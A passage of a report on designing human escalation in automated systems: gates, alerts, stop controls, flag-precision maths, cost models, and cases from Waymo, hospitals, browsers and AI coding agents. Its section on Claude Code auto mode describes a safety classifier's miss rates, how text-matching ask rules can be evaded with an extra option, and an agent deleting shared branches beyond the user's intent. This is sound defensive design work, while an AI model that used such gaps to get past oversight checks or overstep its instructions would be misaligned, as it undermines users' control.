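# Designing escalation to humans in automated systems: blocking gates, alerts and stop controls

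## The parts of an escalation and the terms used for them

An automated system escalates when it passes a case to a person for a decision. A bank's software may pass a suspicious transfer to an analyst. A driverless taxi may send pictures of a blocked road to a remote operator. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, may show its user a prompt before it deletes a file. To involve a person, designers can have the system hold an action until someone approves it, have it carry on and raise an alert, or give people a control that halts it whenever they choose.

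Escalation is part of human oversight, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply answers from which a model learns. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles, and the phrase doesn't specify whether the system waits for the human.

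### One escalation from start to finish

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent proposes to refund $900 to a card that the customer added to the account this morning. The trigger is what picks this refund out from the hundreds of ordinary ones. It can be a simple rule, such as "any refund above $500", or a score. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents that gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the doubtful ones. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a person, and the rest run. Lowering the threshold sends more cases to people.

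The system then either holds the refund or pays it while the reviewer looks. Holding is easy in software because frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph, include a function that pauses the agent until someone responds. Turan considers this kind of pause readily available and the choice of which actions to stop the hard part. That is fair for refunds and file deletions, but a vehicle in moving traffic has no equivalent function, because standing still is also an action with risks.

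The case next goes through a channel, such as a queue on a screen, a phone call or an email. The channel can undo the rest of the design, because if nobody opens an email until morning, a five-minute hold lasts overnight. The case comes with information: the amount, the new card, the order history and the reason the trigger fired.

The reviewer is the person who decides. In a shop, the reviewer may be an employee with authority over refunds. With AI agents, it is very often the user, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that prompts for approval during a task blur the line between using a system and overseeing it. The user wants the job finished but also has to judge whether it should go ahead.

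The reviewer may approve the refund, refuse it, reduce it or ask the customer for proof. Some designs offer only approval and refusal, while Mitchell and colleagues describe gates that offer several alternatives. The default is what happens if the reviewer never answers, which may be that the refund lapses, goes through or stays in the queue. Every escalation has a default, even if its designers never thought about it. For example, if the queue has no time limit, the refund waits there indefinitely.

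The last part is the decision's effect on the system. The shop pays or keeps the money, and the agent must then tell the customer, propose a smaller sum or end the task. Developers can also use approvals to adjust the trigger or train the model, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. If approvals count as proof of good work, and tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training will favour smooth proposals over sound ones. They infer this danger from how such systems learn and have not measured it.

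### Hard blocks, gates, soft blocks, alerts and stop controls

The devices a designer can choose from differ in whether the action waits and whether the person at the screen can proceed anyway. The person at the screen is whoever is doing the work, such as a clerk handling the refund with the agent. The reviewer may be someone else.

| Device | Does the action wait? | Can the person at the screen proceed anyway? |
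|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Yes, and nothing at the screen releases it | No |
| Blocking gate | Yes, until a reviewer approves or refuses | Only with the reviewer's approval |
| Soft block | Yes, until the person dismisses the warning or gives a reason | Yes |
| Alert | No | Yes; the work never stopped |
| Stop control | No; the system runs until a person halts it | Yes, until someone uses the control |

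The flight computers of the Airbus A320 impose hard limits on bank and pitch, which the pilot cannot exceed from the controls without switching off part of those computers. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had soft limits, which its pilots could exceed by applying more force. The A320's limits are hard only for someone using the controls in the normal way. Most hard blocks are similar, in that an administrator can change a rule that a clerk has to follow.

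Blocking gates and soft blocks are easy to confuse when the user is also the reviewer, because both then consist of a box on the screen with a button to go ahead. They differ in who started the action. At a gate, the system proposes an action and a person approves it. At a soft block, the person has begun an action, such as a manual refund to a closed account, and the software warns against it. Proceeding despite the warning is an override, but approving the system's proposal at a gate is not, so anyone who counts overrides to judge a system should count the two separately.

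An alert leaves the system running, so its value depends on what a person can still repair. Magical's *Human intervention and review*, a help page for customers who set up AI agents, bases the choice between two settings on this. Under "supervised autonomy", the agent acts at once, and a person reviews the logged decisions within a fixed period. Under "human-in-the-loop", which has a narrower meaning here than in general use, the agent recommends an action and a person approves it before anything happens. The page's test for supervised autonomy is whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. That depends on the reversal window, the time within which someone can still undo an action with little effort or expense. For example, if a shop can recall a refund until the evening, an alert at noon may be early enough. If the customer has already withdrawn the money as cash, the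 alert comes too late to prevent the loss.

Unlike all of these, a stop control needs no trigger. The person must notice the trouble and decide when to use the control. An experimental manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s had a stop button that ended all movement until the operator signalled the arm to continue or returned it to standby. The operator could also take over directly by pulling on the control stick. Designers often pair a stop control with an alert so that a person knows when to consider using it.

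### Management by consent and management by exception

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which describe how much a computer may do without asking a person. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4, and the person acts. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, reports only if it decides to at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

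Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects, so silence counts as permission. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) places consent at level 5 of automation and exception at level 6. A blocking gate that refuses a refund when nobody answers works by consent. If a timer instead approves the refund after ten minutes, the gate works by exception, though the reviewer's screen may look exactly the same.

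Airliners use both consent and exception. The A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action, which is consent. For much of the rest of the flight, the flight management computer follows its programmed route unless the pilots change it. This is exception in a looser sense than level 6, because the pilots get no countdown in which to veto each turn. This difference matters to a designer because a countdown lets a person prevent an action rather than only cut it short after noticing it under way.

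Critics have faulted the scale for ranking automation along a single dimension. Later researchers, including Sheridan, distinguished between gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a refund agent can look up the order, assess the claim and choose the amount without help, but still need a person's consent to pay.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task mattered less. These are stated preferences and don't show which arrangement leads to better flying.

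Experiments with simulated drones come closer to addressing that question, but their results differ. In one study reviewed in the 2005 report by Mitchell and colleagues, operators supervised up to four drones, and consent gave them better awareness of the situation and better performance than either manual control or exception. A later study by the same group found no difference in performance between consent and exception. Under exception, when the computer announced what it was about to do, operators tended to carry out the action themselves instead of letting the veto time run out, so they were working by something close to consent. Shorter veto times raised their workload and made their performance worse.

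Mitchell and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with one operator in charge of four drones. Exception did best on several measures, and a designer who looked only at the overall scores would have chosen it, but it also produced more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

### Misses, false alarms and correct flags

A trigger makes a miss when it fails to flag a harmful action, and a false alarm when it flags a harmless one. A rate for either needs a denominator, and Turan uses all dangerous actions for misses and all safe actions for false alarms. Neither rate measures how likely a flagged action is to be harmful. For that, a reviewer needs the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision or positive predictive value.

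An invented example makes the difference plain. A customer-service agent proposes 1,000 refunds and account changes in a 10-hour day, and 10 of them are seriously wrong. The trigger flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the rest. On an average day this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| All others | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

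Reviewers therefore receive 58.5 flags a day, of which 9 (15.4%) are correct. Almost 85% of the flags are false alarms, even though the system flags only 5% of harmless actions, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

In general, let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the trigger flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. Then

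share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.01, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the share of flags that are correct is 0.009 / 0.0585, or 15.4%. Catching all ten wrong actions would raise it only to 16.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% would raise it to 26.7%. The frequency of wrong actions has a larger effect than either change. With the same trigger, two in three flags would be correct if 100 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, but fewer than one in fifty if only one were wrong.

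For this reason, the share of correct flags in a test can mislead. Turan tested his guard on 125 actions by coding agents, a set he deliberately weighted towards hard cases. By his labels, 83 of them were dangerous, so a guard that flagged every action would be correct 66% of the time. In the refund example, a trigger that flagged everything would be correct 1% of the time.

All of these figures also depend on someone being able to tell which actions were harmful. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. Their agreement reached 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45, so a flag that was correct by one reviewer's labels was often a false alarm by the other's. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.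 Turan adds that this problem doesn't arise where the truth eventually comes out, as it does with bank fraud. That applies to a refund to a thief, but it may not apply to a generous refund to an angry customer, and the shop would have to decide what "seriously wrong" means before it could count its ten.

The trigger alone prevents none of the nine wrong actions it flags. With a blocking gate, all nine wait for a reviewer, who still has to recognise them among about fifty harmless ones. With an alert, they take effect immediately, and the reviewer has to recognise them before the reversal window closes. The tenth wrong action goes through unflagged in either design, and only a later check, a complaint or someone ready to use the stop control will catch it.

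## Choosing between holding an action and raising an alert

A gate delays honest customers along with dishonest ones, while an alert may reach the reviewer too late to undo the action. The choice depends on how much harm the delay would do and how often the reviewer would respond too late, so it can differ between two actions of the same agent.

### A procedure for sorting actions

The designer begins by listing each action the system can take. The refund agent can look up an order, refund the original card, refund a new card, email a gift code and, unless someone prevents it, raise its own refund limit. Broader categories don't work because similar actions can need different controls. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automating software security, allows software to attack an isolated copy of a system to look for weaknesses without approval for each attack, but requires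 a person to approve an attack on the live system.

The next step is to rate the worst loss each action could cause. For a refund, this is roughly the amount paid. Other actions may harm people outside the company, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises more scrutiny for these than for purely local ones. The guide also advises scrutiny when an action is new to the agent or rests on an uncertain reading of the user's request. Novelty and uncertainty make an error more likely but don't increase the loss, so they belong in the trigger.

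The designer then finds the reversal window, and has to be strict about what counts as undoing an action. A web search that contains a customer's bank details discloses them to another company, and nobody can withdraw that disclosure, yet the guide lists web searches among the reversible actions that generally need no approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an experimental interface for supervising web agents, exempts a search from approval only if the query isn't sensitive. A language model applies this rule, with instructions to require approval whenever it is unsure.

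The time available to reverse an action can also change. In the security framework, software needs a person's approval to disconnect a live computer from the network unless automatic restoration has been built and tested. With tested restoration, the software may disconnect the computer immediately, and a person can intervene. A block on a suspicious internet address can likewise expire automatically. For actions like these, building a reliable undo may be cheaper than staffing a gate.

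The next factor to consider after the reversal window is the response time, which runs from the alert until someone has undone the action. An alert is enough only if the response usually comes within the reversal window. Average response times can be misleading, because reviewers who answer within ten minutes by day and six hours by night may look quick on average and still miss every one-hour window at night. The designer needs to know what share of responses come too late, including those at night and on the busiest days.

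Designers also need to weigh the harm that holding an action can do. If a hospital's software holds an antibiotic order until a pharmacist answers, the patient goes without the drug until then. Waymo's driverless taxis ran into a similar problem in December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and slow responses in some cases added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described the cars as freezing and causing traffic jams. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some of the taxis were blocking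 one another, so staff might have to free one car before they could move the next.

On an ordinary day, a taxi that waits a few seconds for an answer causes almost no disruption. During the power failure, each wait was longer and held up other traffic, including other Waymo cars. A designer who estimates the disruption from a hold using ordinary days will therefore underestimate it for days when many cases arrive together.

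Some actions can't wait for a person. If attackers are trying thousands of stolen passwords, software must slow them down before anyone could read a prompt. For such cases, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that an accountable person decide in advance what the software may do at speed, restrict it to actions that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time, and have people audit the results. If an action falls outside those limits and can't wait for approval, the software should be unable to take it.

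The last step is to assign each action a device. A log entry, which nobody has to read at the time, is enough for looking up an order. An alert suits an action that people can usually undo in time, and a gate suits one that they usually can't, if waiting does less harm than the errors the gate prevents. A hard block is for actions that nobody should be able to approve from the screen, such as the agent raising its own refund limit.

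An automated system needs authority to act even when the expected downsides are small. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes that an assistant choose between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting by weighing the expected benefits against the downsides, including interrupting the user and having to reverse a mistake. The framework still rules out any external action if it is unknown whether the user has authorised it, but the assistant may ask.

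### The cost of each choice in the refund example

Suppose that holding a flagged refund costs the shop $2 on average, mostly in customers who complain or shop elsewhere next time. Call this cost *C*. An alert causes a loss only if the flag was correct and the response came too late. Its expected cost is *s* × *q* × *H*, where *s* is the share of flags that are correct, *q* is the chance that the response misses the reversal window, and *H* is the loss from a bad refund. Holding is cheaper when

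*H* > *C* / (*s* × *q*)

For the shop's trigger, *s* is 0.154. If *q* is 0.046, the two designs cost the same when the loss is about $280, though *q* depends on how busy the reviewers are. For an irreversible action, every response is too late, so *q* is 1 and the break-even loss falls to $13.

Bad refunds that the trigger misses don't affect the comparison, because neither design stops them. The reviewers' time drops out as well, since someone has to read each flag either way. Applied to four flagged actions, the rule gives:

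| Flagged action | Can the shop undo it? | Expected loss without a hold | Cheapest device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $100 | Yes, until the evening | $0.71 | Alert |
| Refund of $900 | Yes, until the evening | $6.38 | Gate |
| Gift code for $5, sent by email and spent at once | No | $0.77 | Log entry |
| Gift code for $50, sent by email and spent at once | No | $7.70 | Gate |

The $50 gift code needs a gate, even though the $100 refund doesn't. The $5 code isn't worth holding, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises that irreversible actions always warrant approval. It isn't worth an alert either, because the reviewer could only watch for the next one. The table uses the same share of correct flags for every row, which a real shop shouldn't do. If flags on new cards are correct more often than flags on old ones, the break-even for new cards is lower.

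This comparison assumes that reviewers judge equally well at a gate and after an alert, and the figures assume that they recognise every bad refund they look at. If they recognise only half under both designs, a gate prevents half as much loss, and the break-even doubles to about $565.

If the two designs affect judgement differently, the result can reverse. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of bad refunds when they read alerts but only 70% at a gate, where an impatient customer is waiting. Late responses reduce the 90% to about 86%, but the alert still prevents more losses than the gate and delays nobody, so it is the better choice for a refund of any size. For an irreversible action, the same difference matters little because the gate still stops 70% of bad cases while the alert stops none, and the break-even rises only to about $19.

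*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that something like this does happen, and that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of actions within well-chosen limits. It extends earlier research on complacency in monitoring but doesn't report a trial comparing the two arrangements. Until there is better evidence, the break-even point for a reversible action is only as reliable as the assumption of equal judgement.

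Treating each refund separately is a further simplification. If an agent updates a customer's record wrongly and then bases later decisions on it, one unreviewed error leads to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that run without review. Let *a* be that share, *r* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spread, and *β* the strength of the spread. The expected cost per action is

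(1 − *a*)*r* + *ah*(1 + *βa*)

Without spread, *β* is zero, and the best choice is to review everything if *h* exceeds *r* and nothing otherwise. With spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*r* − *h*) / (2*βh*), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. In one example from the book, the harm is a third of the cost of a review and the best share to leave unreviewed is 0.78, which implies a *β* of about 1.3. About a fifth of actions should then be reviewed, even though each review costs three times the harm that the action would cause by itself. The model treats all actions as equally risky, so it can be used to estimate how many to review but not to choose which ones.

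### Forms between a gate and an alert

A delay during which a person may veto the action, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, gives the reviewer time to step in and limits how long the customer waits. It is most useful for actions that can't be undone once they happen. For example, if a shop waits ten minutes before sending a gift code, someone can cancel it during that time. But if reviewers usually take an hour to respond, a ten-minute delay will catch few errors.

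A soft block can require a clerk who wants to refund a closed account to type a reason for the refund. This adds only a few seconds, and no second employee has to be available. An auditor can also check the reason later. But the clerk still makes the decision, so a soft block offers little protection if the clerk is dishonest or has misunderstood the rules.

Undo after the fact lets the action run and relies on someone to reverse it if necessary. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "accept edits" mode that works this way, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The agent edits files in the user's working folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files, so they can restore any that the agent damaged. Saved versions protect only the files themselves, so restoring a price list doesn't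 correct orders that customers have already placed at the wrong prices.

Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan but normally can't change the user's code until the user approves. The user can then let the agent carry out the plan with automatic checks, approve each edit separately, or send the plan back with comments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Users may read plans more carefully. A plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command to run a test, and they may reject a reasonable plan because they want to refine it. The figures don't separate these explanations or show how many harmful steps users catch in either case. A plan also can't list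 every command the agent will need, so individual steps still need some control after the plan is approved.

A person can also approve a type of action once and let later actions of that type run. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* accepts such standing approvals for routine work if each covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource and someone can revoke it. It advises against "wildcard" approvals, which cover every future action of a type. In June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that pre-approved shell commands, and Anthropic reports that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

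### How Claude Code's auto mode handles an action

Auto mode combines several of these devices. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a middle option between asking the user about every command and asking about none. In August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default. New interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, with some exceptions, such as organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for health data.

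Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a body of code). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In auto mode, such a command goes through the following steps.

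1. Permission rules come first. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule brings up a prompt for the user, and an allow rule normally lets the command run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. If no rule applies, actions that only read information and edits within the working folder generally go ahead. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command moves on.
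3. A classifier, which is a second language model, judges the command before it runs. It blocks the deletion, because "clean up old branches" doesn't specify that the user wanted branches deleted from the server.
4. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry, but the agent doesn't wait for this.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

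Anthropic's guidance for administrators sets out the order in which the classifier's rules take precedence. Hard denies come first, and nothing the user writes in the conversation can lift them. The built-in hard deny covers sending data such as code or passwords to an outside destination. Soft denies cover destructive actions, and a listed exception or a user's request for the exact action overrides them. For example, "You can force-push" (permission to overwrite a shared history of changes) does not lift a soft deny, because the user must also name the branch to overwrite.

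A soft deny thus resembles a soft block that requires a reason, except that the user has to describe the danger instead of justifying it. A hard deny, like the A320's flight limits, can still be bypassed, since a user can leave auto mode or type the command themselves. Administrators can set a firmer barrier with a deny rule, which takes effect before the classifier and applies in every mode.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, tuned to block when in doubt, screens every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower check with written reasoning reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process only 0.4%. But the full process also missed more of the 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions,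 17% compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. After tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks differ from the 52 real cases, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

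Anthropic withholds part of the record from the classifier to make it harder to manipulate. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. But withholding this material also means the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

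Auto mode differs from an ordinary approval gate in the order of its steps. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which deny rules come first, allow rules second, and a person decides everything else. In auto mode the classifier replaces that person, and a false alarm usually makes the agent try again rather than interrupting the user. But people mostly become involved after repeated blocks. If the classifier lets a harmful command through, the user gets no alert or prompt, whereas the usual pattern would have given them a chance to stop it. Anthropic argues that users rarely take this chance, and in its own experiment paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

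Returning to manual approval after a series of blocks also has a weakness. When the user approves the action, it runs and auto mode resumes, so one click decides both whether the command is acceptable and whether the agent should go back to working without prompts. Anthropic's original design ended the run if nobody was present to answer. According to its current documentation, the agent instead continues without the blocked action.

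Users can add an ask rule to gate particular commands, such as every command that sends code to the shared server. The rule matches the text of a command, so the same command with an extra option in the middle can get past it. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation also works, because the classifier treats this as a reason to block, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for an action that must never happen.

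### AWS's tiers and two kinds of confirmation

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and just run. "Notify" actions are medium-risk and run while the system notifies an operator. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person. In this report's terms, the three tiers correspond to log entries, alerts and gates. The guidance recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway between the agent and the systems it acts on, so that the agent can't skip a check by ignoring its instructions.

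The tiers cover only part of the procedure because they account for the worst loss and whether an action is reversible, but not for whether operators respond in time to reverse it. For example, an address change that the shop can reverse for five minutes would fit the notify tier, but operators who usually take an hour to respond would be too late to reverse it. Designers who adopt the tiers should add a response time to the definition of "notify".

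AWS's guidance on critical decisions lets an agent read information freely but requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes to data, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A small, reversible change to a customer's record would therefore wait for a person under this page of AWS's guidance but run unattended under the other. The cost rule favours letting it run, unless the possible loss is large or reviewers respond slowly.

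AWS and Anthropic also respond differently to the danger that hostile text could influence the check. Anthropic uses a language model and keeps most outside text away from it. AWS advises that fixed rules ultimately determine how risky an action is, and that any language model exposed to the same untrusted text serve only as an additional input. Fixed rules are easier to predict and can use signals such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests. But it is hard to write a fixed rule that determines whether "clean up old branches" authorises a deletion, and Anthropic built its classifier to make that kind of judgement.

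AWS describes a claims-processing system for public bodies in which an agent gathers the evidence, calculates eligibility and drafts the decision. One set of rules lets the agent complete routine cases and holds exceptional ones for a person's approval. If one rule permits an action and another forbids it, the prohibition applies.

When an action needs human review, the designer has to decide what the reviewer can do. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares two methods in Bedrock Agents, the company's service for building agents. With user confirmation, the agent shows the user the action and its details, and the user accepts or rejects it. With return of control, the agent prepares the action and passes it to the surrounding application, where the user can edit the details before the application carries it out.

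AWS illustrates the difference with an assistant that books leave. An employee asks for three days off and notices on the form that the leave starts on a Sunday. With user confirmation, the employee would have to reject the request and explain the mistake, whereas return of control lets the employee correct the date and submit the form. Return of control takes more work to build and requires a second check. The agent has confirmed that three days fit within the employee's balance of five, but the employee could then change the number to 100, and only the application can reject that. A shop that lets reviewers change the amount of a refund needs the same safeguard, because the trigger assessed the amount the agent proposed, not the one the reviewer entered.

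## What studies and incidents show when blocks and alerts are compared

The most direct experiments on whether people judge as well at a gate as they do after an alert come from web browsers and hospitals. In a trading accident at Citigroup, the same mistaken order triggered both blocks and alerts. The evidence on AI agents is thinner and consists mostly of usage records and surveys.

### Browser warnings that interrupt and warnings that don't

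*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) tested how well browser warnings protected people from phishing, the use of fake emails and websites to collect passwords or card details. The researchers recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for what they called a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy one cheap item from Amazon and another from eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent an email that imitated the shop and linked to a fake login page, then asked the participant to check their email for a confirmation.

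Almost everyone followed a link. Firefox 2.0 then dimmed the page and showed a box over it offering a choice between leaving and continuing. Internet Explorer 7 had two warnings. One filled the screen and recommended closing the page but let the user continue. The other was a small box that the user could only dismiss. The Firefox box and the full-screen warning were soft blocks, while the small box worked more like an alert. Ten people with older browsers got no warning.

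| Warning | Participants | Gave details to a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, soft block | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, soft block | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer, alert | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| None | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The alert did no better than no warning, while Internet Explorer's soft block halved the share of people who gave their details away. But the soft blocks in Internet Explorer and Firefox also differed by 45 percentage points, as much as Internet Explorer's soft block differed from its alert. Egelman and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two browsers to the fact that Internet Explorer's soft block looked like its warning for faulty security certificates. Half the people shown it said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it in full and more likely to ignore it.

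The alert could also take five seconds to appear, and if the user was already typing, the keystrokes dismissed it. Other alerts needn't have this fault. Six of the ten people in that group missed the alert at least once, and two never saw it. The experiment therefore can't show how well an alert would have worked if everyone had noticed it.

Soft blocks protected even users who didn't read them, because the page stayed closed unless the user chose to open it. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it, went back to the email and tried the link again four or five times before giving up. Both thought the website wasn't working.

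The researchers grouped participants by the browser they already used instead of assigning browsers at random. They found no difference between the groups in time spent online, but groups of 10 and 20 are small. With 20 people, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Every warning in the experiment was correct, and each participant met at most two fake sites. Browser makers have since dropped or changed most of the warnings of that period. The study is good evidence that a soft block can protect consumers when it is rare, correct and unlike the other messages they see, but weaker evidence about a prompt that appears forty times a day.

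### A near-hard stop on drug orders

Hospitals show warnings to professionals, who see them far more often. A hospital "hard stop" isn't always a hard block. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, define the term to include a stop that users can get past by taking a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist. That kind of stop is closer to a blocking gate, with the pharmacist as reviewer.

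*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a stop of this kind at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

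The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, pharmacists continued phoning. In the other group, the software blocked the order for the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician could then discontinue one drug or phone the pharmacy to get the order through. Clinicians could also override the block without a pharmacist if the patient took the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, but they used this exemption for only seven alerts.

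The desired response was to go ten minutes without reordering the drug. Clinicians did this after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), compared with 20 of the 148 control-group orders (13.5%) that would have set off the block. The share of cases in which clinicians reordered was about half as high with the block (42.8%) as without it (86.5%), which is a large effect for a change to one screen. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who met the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds.

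The ten-minute limit favors a block over a phone call. If a pharmacist called after half an hour and the clinician then cancelled the drug, the main measure may not have included that cancellation. The control group also saw no on-screen warning, so the trial compared a near-hard stop with a pharmacist's call and can't show how much better the stop was than a soft block.

The university's institutional review board, which protects research participants, was so confident in the block that it at first questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the study on condition that the researchers check for unintended harm every month. It later ended the study early because four patients in the group with the block had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment.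 The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board judged the risk serious enough to stop the study.

If clinicians who met the block had responded like the control group, they would have given the desired response about 26 times instead of 111. The block thus added about 85 desired responses, but also led to four serious delays or omissions. The 194 blocks involved only 52 patients, so at most 52 can have benefited. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because that would depend on how many patients who received both drugs went on to bleed. The board had to decide without knowing how many bleeds the block had prevented.

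The four cases also show a weakness in using an average cost for a hold, as in the refund example. Most of these blocks may have delayed a clinician by a minute or two, but a few made a patient miss days of treatment. A designer who measured only the typical wait would have judged the block almost harmless.

The effect also weakened over time. The share of desired responses from clinicians was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. A pilot of a few weeks would have overestimated how well the block worked later.

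In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Brian Strom, who led the trial, concludes from it that hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is a prescription of isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Blocking that prescription would be wrong less often than blocking the antibiotic, because some patients on warfarin do need the antibiotic and a hard alert will eventually stop one of them from getting it.

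Evidence is weaker for passive medical alerts, which don't interrupt the prescriber. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomised trials only for alerts that interrupt. All the studies of passive alerts in the review reported positive results, but none was a randomised trial, so some other change at the hospital might explain the improvement. The value of passive alerts is therefore uncertain.

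### How often prescribers override warnings, and how often they are right

Prescribers often override warnings that leave the decision to them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists, physicians or nurses checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

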